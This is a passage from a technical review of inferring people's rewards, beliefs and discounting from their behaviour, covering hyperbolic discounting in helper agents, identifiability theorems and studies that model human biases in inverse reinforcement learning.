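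A more established stand-in is exp(−k), which treats the hazard as fixed at its average value, k. In hazard terms, γ_safe is the average chance of surviving one step, and this is always higher than the chance of surviving at the average hazard. The gap is small for patient people and large for impatient ones:

| k | γ_safe | exp(−k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.007 |

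Both γ_safe and exp(−k) exaggerate the person's impatience, but exp(−k) does so more. Suppose k = 1, the distractor is one step away, and the goal, worth 1, is four steps away. The person gives in if the distractor is worth more than 0.25. A helper using γ_safe predicts that they will give in above 0.125, and one using exp(−k) predicts it above 0.05. If the distractor is worth 0.1, only the helper using exp(−k) intervenes, and it does so needlessly. At 0.2 both intervene needlessly, and at 0.3 both are right to intervene.

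The proof that γ_safe misses no necessary intervention assumes that the result of every action is certain, that effort carries no penalty and that the person always takes the action they value most. The helper must also assume that an intervention makes the person perfectly patient. Otherwise, the helper might recognise that the person is about to give in but decide that helping would be useless.

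### When the simpler model did better

Moore and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in simulations. They ran each method five times in each of 1,000 randomly generated environments with 8 to 20 states. The simulated people had values of k between 0.1 and 5, disliked effort and made occasional errors. The helper knew k, but in most versions it had to learn which states actions led to by observing what happened during 100 episodes.

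The hyperbolic helper averaged optimal Q-values over 500 sampled values of γ. When it was given the true transitions, it did as well as a helper with complete information, so the overvaluation seen in the gym example did not hurt its performance here. When it had to learn the transitions, all the exponential approximations that Moore and colleagues tried earned more reward than it did, and γ_safe did best among the fixed ones. Using up to 2,000 samples or computing the average in other ways did not help, and the hyperbolic calculation took several orders of magnitude more computing time.

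The hyperbolic helper still predicted the person's Q-values more accurately, but it did worse because its mistakes more often led it to withhold help that the person needed. A mistaken map of the environment can make the goal seem nearer than it is. The stand-ins have a built-in margin for that error, which a helper with an accurate view of the person's patience lacks. It is better to err on the side of helping because the loss is 2 when the person ends at the distractor instead of the goal, while the penalty for an intervention is 0.1.

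Always intervening nevertheless earned little reward and had a false positive rate of 0.8, compared with 0.075 for exp(−k). Raising γ_safe by 0.2 caused more missed interventions. The advantage of γ_safe over exp(−k) grew with k, though exp(−k) did slightly better for the most patient people. Learning γ from the person's behaviour did worse than fixing it at γ_safe, especially in early episodes and when the goal was close. Adding randomness to the transitions did not change the main pattern.

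The helpers differed in more than the shape of the discount function. Those with a fixed γ assumed that interventions had the greatest possible effect, while the hyperbolic helper used the true effect, so its discount function was not the only reason it intervened less. Every episode also started in a state where help was needed, which favours methods that intervene more readily. A hyperbolic helper with a deliberately exaggerated k might have done as well as γ_safe, but Moore and colleagues did not test one. Their results show that a cautious simple model can beat an accurate one when the environment is uncertain and failing to help has serious consequences, but not that the advantage comes from exponential discounting.

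All the people in the study were simulated. A real helper would have to estimate k, perhaps with a questionnaire, and Moore and colleagues leave open how accurate that estimate would be. Errors in k would affect both the hyperbolic model and exp(−k).

The simulated people also never replanned, so the study contains no preference reversals. This matters most when the help is a commitment. At the gym, a person with k = 1 has a γ_safe of 0.5. The stand-in correctly predicts that a member will go home unless encouraged to exercise. But it values a membership that obliges the person to exercise at −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5, so it predicts that they will refuse. Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents with k = 1 all value this membership at 1 and accept. A helper relying on γ_safe would never offer the one contract that gets the naive and sophisticated agents to exercise.

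## Whether behaviour can separate wants, beliefs and discounting

If a model represents every error as part of the reward, the analyst has to infer only the reward. If it represents false beliefs and present bias separately, the analyst must infer them too, from the same behaviour. Someone who stays up to watch another episode may like the series more than the analyst thinks, misjudge how tired they will be, or care too little about the next morning. Even unlimited data would distinguish these explanations only if the model is identifiable, meaning that different combinations of wants, beliefs and discounting predict different behaviour.

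### Counting the unknowns

With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers. Rawat and Rust count the numbers needed to explain it as

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

With 10 states and 2 actions, the policy supplies 10 numbers, but the explanation has 211: 1 for the discount factor, 10 for the reward, and 200 for the person's beliefs about what each action leads to.

The count is rough. It omits one of the two rewards in each state, as though the analyst knew it, and it counts all 200 beliefs, although 20 of them follow from the rest because probabilities add up to one. Correcting for both gives 201 unknowns. Replacing the single discount factor with a separate weight for each delay adds more. On any of these counts, there are about 20 unknowns for each number observed.

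More observations of the same choices don't help, because they only measure the same ten numbers more precisely. The analyst needs either new situations or assumptions from outside the data.

### A planner for every reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) combines everything between a person's wants and their behaviour, including beliefs, discounting, biases and skill, into a single function called the planner. A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy, so explaining a policy π means finding a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

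They prove that for any policy and any reward whatsoever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it is given. For the person who stays up because of a false belief about sleep, at least five pairs fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans well, but overestimates the chance of waking rested after an episode | The person's own |
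| Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every action the person takes, 0 for the others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for every action the person takes, 0 for the others |
| Has the same false belief, and picks the worst plan instead of the best | The person's own, with every sign reversed |

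The last pair is the most troubling for anyone who wants to help. An assistant that adopted the reversed reward and knew the facts about sleep would send the person to bed, then give them the easy task if they woke rested and the hard one if they woke tired. Under the person's own reward, this plan is worth 3.33, the lowest possible value, while the best plan is worth 8.46.

A compromise plan offers limited protection. A plan worth v under the person's own reward loses 8.46 − v if that reward is the right one, and v − 3.33 if the reversed reward is. The two losses add up to 5.13, so one is at least 2.56. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the worst possible loss.

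Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an experimenter who watches an optimal agent and can redesign its surroundings, for example by rearranging a maze. If the experimenter can redesign them without limits, a small number of environments is enough to remove the ambiguity that comes from seeing too few situations. But new environments can't distinguish a person who picks the best plan for a reward function R from one who picks the worst plan for −R, because the two act identically in every environment.

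This hardly matters for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, argues that if any two theories predict the same data, their relative probability never changes and either can be used to make predictions. An assistant needs more than predictions because it has to choose which reward to pursue.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns any program for a pair into a program for the policy, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair. A few lines of code also turn the policy into the second, third or fourth pair in the table, so these are all close to the simplest possible.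 The fifth pair differs from the first by two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it contains information that the policy lacks. In an experiment on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's wants would have to include how far anchoring distorted each price, and why it seems to distort the price of chocolate more than that of wine. People's judgements of what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their argument is a conjecture. The argument about the reversed reward does not depend on it, though it assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as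 changing a sign are short.

Their paper considers several ways to exclude the unwanted pairs. One is to penalise programs that run slowly, but this doesn't exclude a planner that ignores its reward, which runs at least as fast as the policy itself. Another is to require that the planner and the reward be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but a pair that combines the second in half of the states with the third in the other half could still meet the requirement. It also doesn't exclude the reversed pair, since changing signs barely alters the complexity of either part.

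A third possibility is to look inside the person's head. Suppose Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which reward she has, because one version calculates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But the analyst would have to know which variable stood for the cards, and the variables in a human brain are not labelled. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, but only if we assume that she then does what serves her wants.

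One objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will suffice.

It is easy to accept that people are at least fairly good at getting what they want, and this assumption rules out the reversed reward. But it also favours the third pair in the table, in which the person is perfectly successful because the reward just describes what they do. Ruling out that pair requires a second assumption, such as that people care about being rested and not only about pressing play. Neither assumption distinguishes a false belief about sleep from a lack of concern for the morning.

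### When the analyst already knows the bias

In their work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate give the analyst a much easier task. The analyst knows the environment, the person's discount function d(t), how noisy their choices are, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated, so only the reward is unknown.

Unlimited observation of a noisy naive person still leaves one free number per state, as it does for an ordinary agent. Two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if

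Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state, where both Q-functions are those of a naive agent. The same result holds for sophisticated agents with their own Q-functions. Skalse and Abate call these relations naive and sophisticated potential shaping. Every choice of Φ yields a reward, which one can calculate by working backwards from the last step, but no simple formula exists like the one for exponential discounting. They have no equivalent result for resolute agents, whose choices can depend on the time.

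The consequences are worse than for an ordinary agent. Consider two naive people with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) who face the choice about the gym:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefit one step later | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to get fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, both agents value buying a membership at 1 and going home at 0. The first expects to exercise after joining, and the second expects to go home. Once they have joined, both value exercising at −1 and going home at 0. Because their Q-values match at every choice, the two agents buy at the same rate and go home at the same rate at every level of noise.

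Suppose an assistant regards the present bias as a mistake and plans with γ = 0.9 instead. For the first person, joining and exercising is worth 8.9, so the assistant should encourage exercise. For the second, joining and exercising is worth 0.1, while joining and going home is worth 1. No amount of data on these choices would let the assistant work out which person it was helping, even though it knew the bias exactly.

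If a person discounts exponentially, an assistant can avoid this problem by planning with that person's γ. Every reward function that fits the person's behaviour then recommends the same policies, as long as the environment stays the same. Planning with a naive person's discount function doesn't avoid the problem, because an assistant that plans resolutely with 1/(1 + t) still sends the first person to exercise and the second one home.

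Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. Let d₁ be the person's discount function and d₂ the one used for planning. For every true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂ whenever

d₁(1)/d₁(0) ≠ d₂(1)/d₂(0)

In words, the two discount functions differ in how much they reduce a reward's value when it arrives one step later instead of immediately. When d₂ is exponential, the two rewards can even have different optimal policies. The theorem applies to resolute, naive and sophisticated agents in any episodic environment where some action changes the chance of reaching a non-terminal state.

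For a person with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the ratio is 1/2, so the theorem covers every exponential planner except one with γ = 0.5. A second theorem covers that planner too. It shows that if two discount functions differ at any delay that could matter, the same failure occurs in at least one environment. The person and the planner differ at two steps, where their weights are 1/3 and 1/4. The proof uses a choice between something now and something t steps later. Adding x to the immediate reward and x/d₁(t) to the later one, where d₁ is the person's discount function, changes both values by x for the person, so their behaviour stays the same. For a planner with a different weight at t, the two values change by different amounts, so a large enough x, positive or negative, reverses its choice.

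These are worst-case results, and they assume that every process ends within a fixed number of steps. The appendix extends some of them to processes that are certain to end eventually, such as tossing a coin until it lands heads. But the theorems make the optimistic assumption that analysts know the discount function, which they would also have to estimate in practice.

### Watching people in different situations

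Closing the gym would distinguish the two members, because the one who wants to get fit would stop buying memberships, while the one who likes being a member would keep buying them.

Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents who discount exponentially. Two environments determine the reward, up to adding a constant everywhere, if no other change to the reward would leave behaviour the same in both. The calculation is simple in the example of the two doors, where swapping the rooms cut the person's chance of going left from 80 to 20 per cent. Let L and R be the rewards for using the left and right doors, and A and B the rewards of the rooms. The log-odds of going left are

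Before the swap: (L − R) + (A − B) = ln 4

After the swap: (L − R) − (A − B) = −ln 4

So L = R, and room A is worth ln 4 more than room B. The person has no preference between the doors.

The environments need to differ substantially. If the only change were that the left door led to room B one time in ten, the log-odds would change by a tenth of A − B. The analyst would have to multiply the observed change by ten to estimate A − B, which would also multiply any sampling error by ten.

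The result also relies on the person having correct beliefs. Suppose nobody tells them about the swap, so they still go left 80 per cent of the time. Both equations then give ln 4, and the analyst concludes that the person likes the left door and doesn't care about the rooms. People's choices provide the most information about their wants just after a situation changes, but that is also when it is hardest to know what they believe about it.

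Cao and colleagues show that a single environment with a deadline can be enough to reveal the reward from how choices change as the deadline approaches, if the reward stays constant and the person's actions can lead to sufficiently varied paths. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to change over time, which adds ambiguity at every step. They select the reward that changes least often, using an algorithm that works back from the end and starts a new period only when no constant reward can explain the choices. Choosing the simplest reward is workable here because the researchers have already specified the planner.

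### Comparing people with different horizons

The choices of two people who want the same things but differ in patience can also reveal what they want. If the choice is between a reward N now and a reward M one step later, the log-odds of waiting are 0.9M − N for a person with γ = 0.9 and 0.5M − N for one with γ = 0.5. These two log-odds determine both rewards, but only if the analyst knows both discount factors, because otherwise the two equations contain four unknowns. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact condition under which this works in larger problems.

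*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the discount factors are unknown. One example is intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. If doctors share a goal and differ only in how far ahead they look, each additional doctor adds one unknown discount factor but also a whole new policy from which to infer the goal.

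Under the entropy model, Yao and colleagues show that if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits all the experts, which reveals the error, or exactly one reward fits, up to a constant, and it may be wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so they conclude that analysts can recover both the reward and the discount factors in many applications. Rawat and Rust describe the work as showing that different horizons identify rewards and discount factors, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

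The method requires people who share a reward. Assuming this may be reasonable for doctors on the same ward, but it is harder to justify for a smoker and a non-smoker, because the analyst is partly trying to find out whether they want the same things.

### Fixing part of the answer in advance

Economists usually observe people in one environment, so they more often rely on assumptions. A common one is rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened, which removes most of the 211 unknowns. But the model then cannot represent a false belief, so the analyst attributes any misjudgement to the reward or the discount factor.

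With the beliefs and the discount factor settled, 20 rewards remain and the policy still supplies only 10 numbers. An anchor action closes the gap. This is an action in each state, written a* below, whose reward the analyst claims to know. With α = 1, the soft value of each state satisfies

V(s) = r(s, a*) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) − log π(a* | s)

This gives one equation per state, which is enough to solve for all the values, and the remaining rewards follow from those values. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues in which the anchor action is to stop reading, which has a reward of zero.

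With the wrong anchor, a model still fits behaviour perfectly, but the inferred reward is wrong. Suppose a reader dislikes the final chapter of a story, at −1, but dislikes leaving the story unfinished even more, at −2. An analyst who sets the value of stopping to zero infers that the chapter is worth +1. The model predicts exactly how often people finish the story, but its reward implies that they enjoy the chapter, when they read it only to avoid the greater discomfort of stopping. Some predictions about new policies don't depend on the choice of anchor, according to work that Rawat and Rust cite, but statements about welfare often do.

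An analyst who knows the reward can estimate beliefs instead, as in the studies of tennis and Lunar Lander, provided they restrict the form those beliefs can take. But outside games and experiments, researchers rarely know what someone is trying to achieve.

To estimate the discount factor as well, economists including Magnac and Thesmar, and later Abbring and Daljord, have used exclusion restrictions, which assume that some factor changes an action's future consequences but not its immediate reward. In the bedtime example, that factor could be tomorrow's work. If only the easy task is available, waking rested makes no difference, so the log-odds of going to bed are −3. If both tasks are available, the log-odds are 4.2γ − 3. The difference between the two is 4.2γ, which gives γ if the analyst knows the rewards for the tasks. Rawat and Rust report that Abbring and Daljord proved the discount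 factor identifiable under rational expectations and certain restrictions on the rewards.

Distinguishing present bias from exponential discounting requires consequences that vary at more than one delay. Someone with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 gives a reward one day away a weight of 0.5, as does an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5. Their choices can differ only when some consequences are at least two days away. At two days, the present-biased person's weight is still 0.5, while the exponential discounter's is 0.25.

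An analyst can still mistake false beliefs for impatience. The person who puts the chance of waking rested after an episode at 0.5 has γ = 0.9, but their log-odds change by only 2.16 between the two kinds of day, because they underestimate how much the episode reduces that chance. An analyst who assumes their beliefs are correct solves 4.2γ = 2.16 and concludes that γ is 0.51. The analyst would then recommend encouraging this person to care more about tomorrow, when they need to learn how the episode affects their sleep.

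### Asking the person

Asking people "How likely are you to wake up rested if you watch another episode?" would separate these two explanations. Someone who answers 0.5 has a false belief, while someone who answers 0.2 and stays up anyway does not. Asking the new gym members whether they hope to get fit would also help where the theorems show that choices alone are not enough.

People's answers to questions can also be unreliable evidence of what they want or believe. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the belief that guides someone's actions may differ from the one they would state. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people report their own values, and that people fail to notice some of their own biases. In one study, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument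 for the other side.

Answering a question is also an action, so interpreting the answer requires a behavioural model. Someone's estimate of their chance of waking rested is relatively easy to interpret, because the analyst can compare it with what happens, but a statement about wants can't be checked this way. When someone says they want to exercise and then goes home, the analyst must decide how much weight to give each of two conflicting pieces of behaviour.

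## Whether modelling the bias improves what is inferred

Researchers usually test a behavioural model on simulated people, because they can choose what a simulated person wants and then check whether an observer infers it. They cannot run this check on real people because, as Chan and colleagues point out, working out a real person's true rewards already requires a behavioural model.

### Inferring wants, beliefs and discounting together

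Evans and colleagues describe a person by their utilities, beliefs, discounting parameter k, noise level α and type. The type is naive, sophisticated or free of time inconsistency. Their program tries combinations of these on a grid and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is, given what the person did. The value of an action at delay d is

Q(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of Q(s′, a′, d + 1)

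A naive person predicts the next action a′ at delay d + 1, and a sophisticated person predicts it at delay 0.

In the main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Suppose k = 1, there is no noise, the shop is three steps from the start and the café is five. At the start, a donut with value D is worth D/4 and a café meal with value C is worth C/6, so the person heads for the café only if C is more than 1.5D. At the shop door they are worth D and C/3, so the person goes in only if C is less than 3D. A naive person who behaves this way therefore values the café between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the donut. An observer who allows only for noise has to treat part of the trip as a random error.

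Evans and colleagues also gave the program three trips by one person. The person ate donuts on two trips and on the third took a detour to the café that avoided the donut shop. The program inferred a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the café trip to noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split.

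People did recognise temptation when they had reason to. In another experiment, 120 participants who had seen the traveller choose the café on earlier trips rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of a new trip. Two further groups, of 31 and 40 people, wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned a preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open, more often than temptation. The program also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency, which requires the utilities to fall within a narrow range.

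The experiments show that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that either interpretation is right, because the traveller was fictional. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

### When a bias reveals more

A biased person's choices can reveal more about what they want than a rational person's. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an episode is worth 1 or 3 to the person in the bedtime example, who makes no random errors. With γ = 0.9, the person goes to bed in both cases, so the observer learns nothing from the choice. With γ = 0.5, going to bed is worth 4.70 and watching is worth either 3.60 or 5.60. The person then watches only if the episode is worth 3, so an observer who knows their γ can infer the reward from a single night.

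The advantage depends on which rewards are possible. If the episode were worth either 3 or 5, the patient person's choice would reveal which, but the impatient person's would not, because they would watch in both cases.

Chan and colleagues compared how much an observer learns from biased and rational simulated people, using 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards each. They gave the observer the correct model of each person and measured the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer assigned to the true reward. With enough data, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a rational one for at least one strength of every type of bias except loss aversion. Optimism of a certain strength was the most informative.

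They also found that a driver who planned less far ahead revealed more about their reward in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in almost the same way under all four, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 (ln 4) expected from guessing. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and merged otherwise. This reduced the log loss to 0.690, about what an observer would get by narrowing the four rewards to two.

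Random errors can help too, since their frequency indicates how much better one action is than another. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy reveals it completely.

### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

These gains require the right model. Suppose a person with γ = 0.5 and α = 1 values the episode at 3, and therefore watches it on about 71 nights in 100. An observer thinks the episode is equally likely to be worth 3 or 5 to this person, knows everything else except γ, and sees the person watch it on seven nights out of ten.

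| γ the observer assumes | Probability the observer gives to the true value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

An observer who ignored the behaviour would have stayed at 50 per cent. More data make the mistake worse. If the person watches on 21 of 30 nights, the observer who assumes 0.9 gives the true value a probability of about 0.01 per cent.

Chan and colleagues found that this also happens in larger problems. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than making no inference at all, and the choice of model mattered much more than which bias the person had. But the model did not need to be exact. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength, or who confused the two forms of myopia (a low γ and a short planning horizon), still did better than one who assumed only noise.

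### How errors in the model carry over to the reward

The bound that Hong and colleagues proved for people with false beliefs also covers myopia. It relies on a condition on how choices respond to the reward. Without such a condition, they could construct, for any problem with continuous actions and any recorded data, a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because the person departs from the observer's model only at the actions that appear in the data.

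The bound applies if the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make that action more likely again. Then

average of ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. The constant c is larger when the curve is more sharply peaked. For a person whose discount rate differs from the assumed one, the average divergence is at most

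2|A| R_max × |γ_assumed − γ_true| / [(1 − γ_assumed)(1 − γ_true)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. For a person with false beliefs, it is at most 2|A| R_max Δ/(1 − γ)², where Δ is the largest total gap between the believed and assumed probabilities for any action.

These limits can be very loose. In the bedtime example, with two actions, a largest reward of 10 and discount rates of 0.5 and 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 320, while the actual divergence at the evening choice is about 0.33. A smaller error in γ or in the dynamics gives a lower limit on how large the resulting error can be, but the limit is a poor guide to the size of that error in a given case.

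Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique reward, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. They bound the error in the inferred reward's parameters, not the loss from acting on that reward in a new environment.

Their simulations with false beliefs and myopia followed the predicted pattern. They also ran a test with human data, recording ten people playing Lunar Lander and training a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The researchers then inferred the pad's location using a series of assumed models, each a mixture of the imitation and a near-optimal player. The inferred location was more accurate when the mixture contained more of the imitation. However, the mixtures differed from the imitation only by being closer to near-optimal play, so the test doesn't show whether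 a model built from psychological theory would be close enough to human behaviour to improve the inference.

### Adjusting only the noise

A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate α from the person's behaviour. In the example with ten nights, an observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.9 but lowers α from 1 to 0.2 gives the true value a probability of 32 per cent instead of 5, and so still favours a wrong value but less confidently.

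*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this approach by first fitting α on tasks with known rewards. With simulated demonstrations, the fitted α led to better inferences than the default of 1 when the simulated person was myopic or judged an experience by its most intense moment. It did not help with optimism. The best α for an optimist varied more from one reward to another, so a value fitted on some tasks suited others less well. For some strengths of optimism, no combination of reward and noise came close to reproducing the person's behaviour. Even where fitting α helped, the inferences were often much worse than those of an observer who knew the true bias.

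The study also found that overestimating α is worse than underestimating it. If a person chooses an option worth 1 less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e^(−α), which is 0.37 for α = 1 but only 0.00005 for α = 10. One slip can therefore practically rule out the true reward when α is set too high, whereas an α that is too low only makes the observer slower to reach a conclusion. Moore and colleagues' helper similarly did better with a model that erred on the cautious side.

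Seven people then each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, on a grid where the controls sometimes slipped. The researchers fitted α on four rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting α improved inference from the demonstrations, which were hard to give, but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could avoid asking for demonstrations from people who were bad at giving them.

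### Learning the bias from data

Assuming a particular bias in advance can lead to wrong inferences about what a person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

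Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the person's way of planning. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates repeated use of the Bellman equation. It takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. They could fit this planner to observed behaviour by adjusting the network's weights, and infer what the person wants by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the reward.

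For any reward and any behaviour, some planner connects the two, so inferring both the planner and the reward from behaviour requires further assumptions. Both algorithms assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. Algorithm 1 also requires some tasks with known rewards. It learns the planner from those tasks, then infers the rewards of the others. Algorithm 2 needs no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

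The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people on 14 × 14 grids, with 8,000 policies for each experiment. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 of these came with known rewards. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward. The first four methods use the neural network. The last replaces it with an exact calculation for a near-optimal person.

| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
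|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Optimal with noise | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Naive with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner improved on the Boltzmann assumption by 10 percentage points with known rewards and by 7 without them. Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is small compared with the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network. Their figures support this for simulated people who made no random errors, where the exact planner did best even when it wrongly assumed they were near-optimal. But the exact planner did far worse than the learned planners for most of the simulated people who did make random errors. Real people make such errors too, so the results are less discouraging for learned planners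 than the conclusion suggests.

Algorithm 2 depended on its optimal starting point. Without it, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 3 per cent of the maximum. Yet when the person was optimal, this version predicted 72 per cent of actions on new maps, compared with 64 per cent for the full algorithm. It predicted actions better but was useless as a guide to what the person wanted, a problem Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans had warned of in a post on misspecified models.

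### Changing the task for short-sighted people

A model of bias can also be useful when the reward is already known. Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, used one to decide how to change a task so that people would do better at it. They proved that a designer who wrongly assumes a standard agent may achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of what they could achieve with the correct model.

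Three hundred workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then played six navigation games on a 10 × 10 grid. They earned bonuses for collecting points but could see rewards only within one, two or three squares. One group played the original games. For a second group, an algorithm changed the rewards on the grid to lead short-sighted players towards the best areas. A third group was offered extra points for particular moves.

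| | Original games | Changed rewards | Offers during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in points | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Points spent on the changes | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Moves matching the short-sighted model | 54% | 54% | 69% |
| Moves matching the standard model | 33% | 37% | 46% |

Both interventions had a net gain of about 69 points. The designer and the workers had the same goal, so a designer using the standard model, which assumes that workers plan perfectly, would have left the games unchanged. The scores in the original games are therefore what the standard model would have achieved.

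The short-sighted model was useful although it failed to predict nearly half of the moves in two of the groups. But Yu and Ho had caused the short-sightedness by hiding the distant rewards, so they knew which bias to model and roughly how strong it was. The experiment doesn't show how well a designer who had to infer a bias from behaviour would do. The offers also told workers where to go, which may explain why more of their moves matched the prediction.

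### People who overlook things or are still learning

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) extends these models to another kind of error, in which drivers plan as if some of the objects around them did not exist. The simulated driver weighs how useful it is to notice each object against the effort of keeping it in mind, and may also habitually ignore certain things, such as ice.

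In one test, the researchers generated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice and fitted a standard model to them. The model included the true rewards, an adjustable bonus for driving on ice, a discount rate and two kinds of noise. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted agent crossed mainly the first and sometimes failed to reach its destination. A more flexible reward might have fitted better, since the bonus could depend only on whether a patch was icy and whether it lay between traffic cones. But the result shows that a plausible set of adjustments can fail even in the environment where the behaviour was recorded.

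Banerjee and colleagues could usually recover a simulated driver's habits when they fitted the correct model. A habit of ignoring parked cars was harder to detect than a habit of ignoring ice or cones, because hitting a car carries such a large penalty that the driver tends to notice cars anyway. The method also worked in ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Dataset, using about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. The researchers assumed the rewards were known and have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

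Someone who is still learning poses a different problem because their behaviour changes while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines two kinds of learner, including the no-regret learner, who may make any mistakes at first as long as their average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. Because this learner's choices improve over time, an observer can find out what is best for them by assuming that their latest choice was right. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better the best option is than the others.

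The second kind of learner chooses by a softmax over estimates that converge on the true values. It keeps choosing the worse options at rates that reflect their value, so an observer who knows α can recover the differences in value from long-run choice frequencies. How a person learns therefore affects what an observer can infer about their wants, even if both kinds of learner end up favouring the same option.

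### Feedback for training language models

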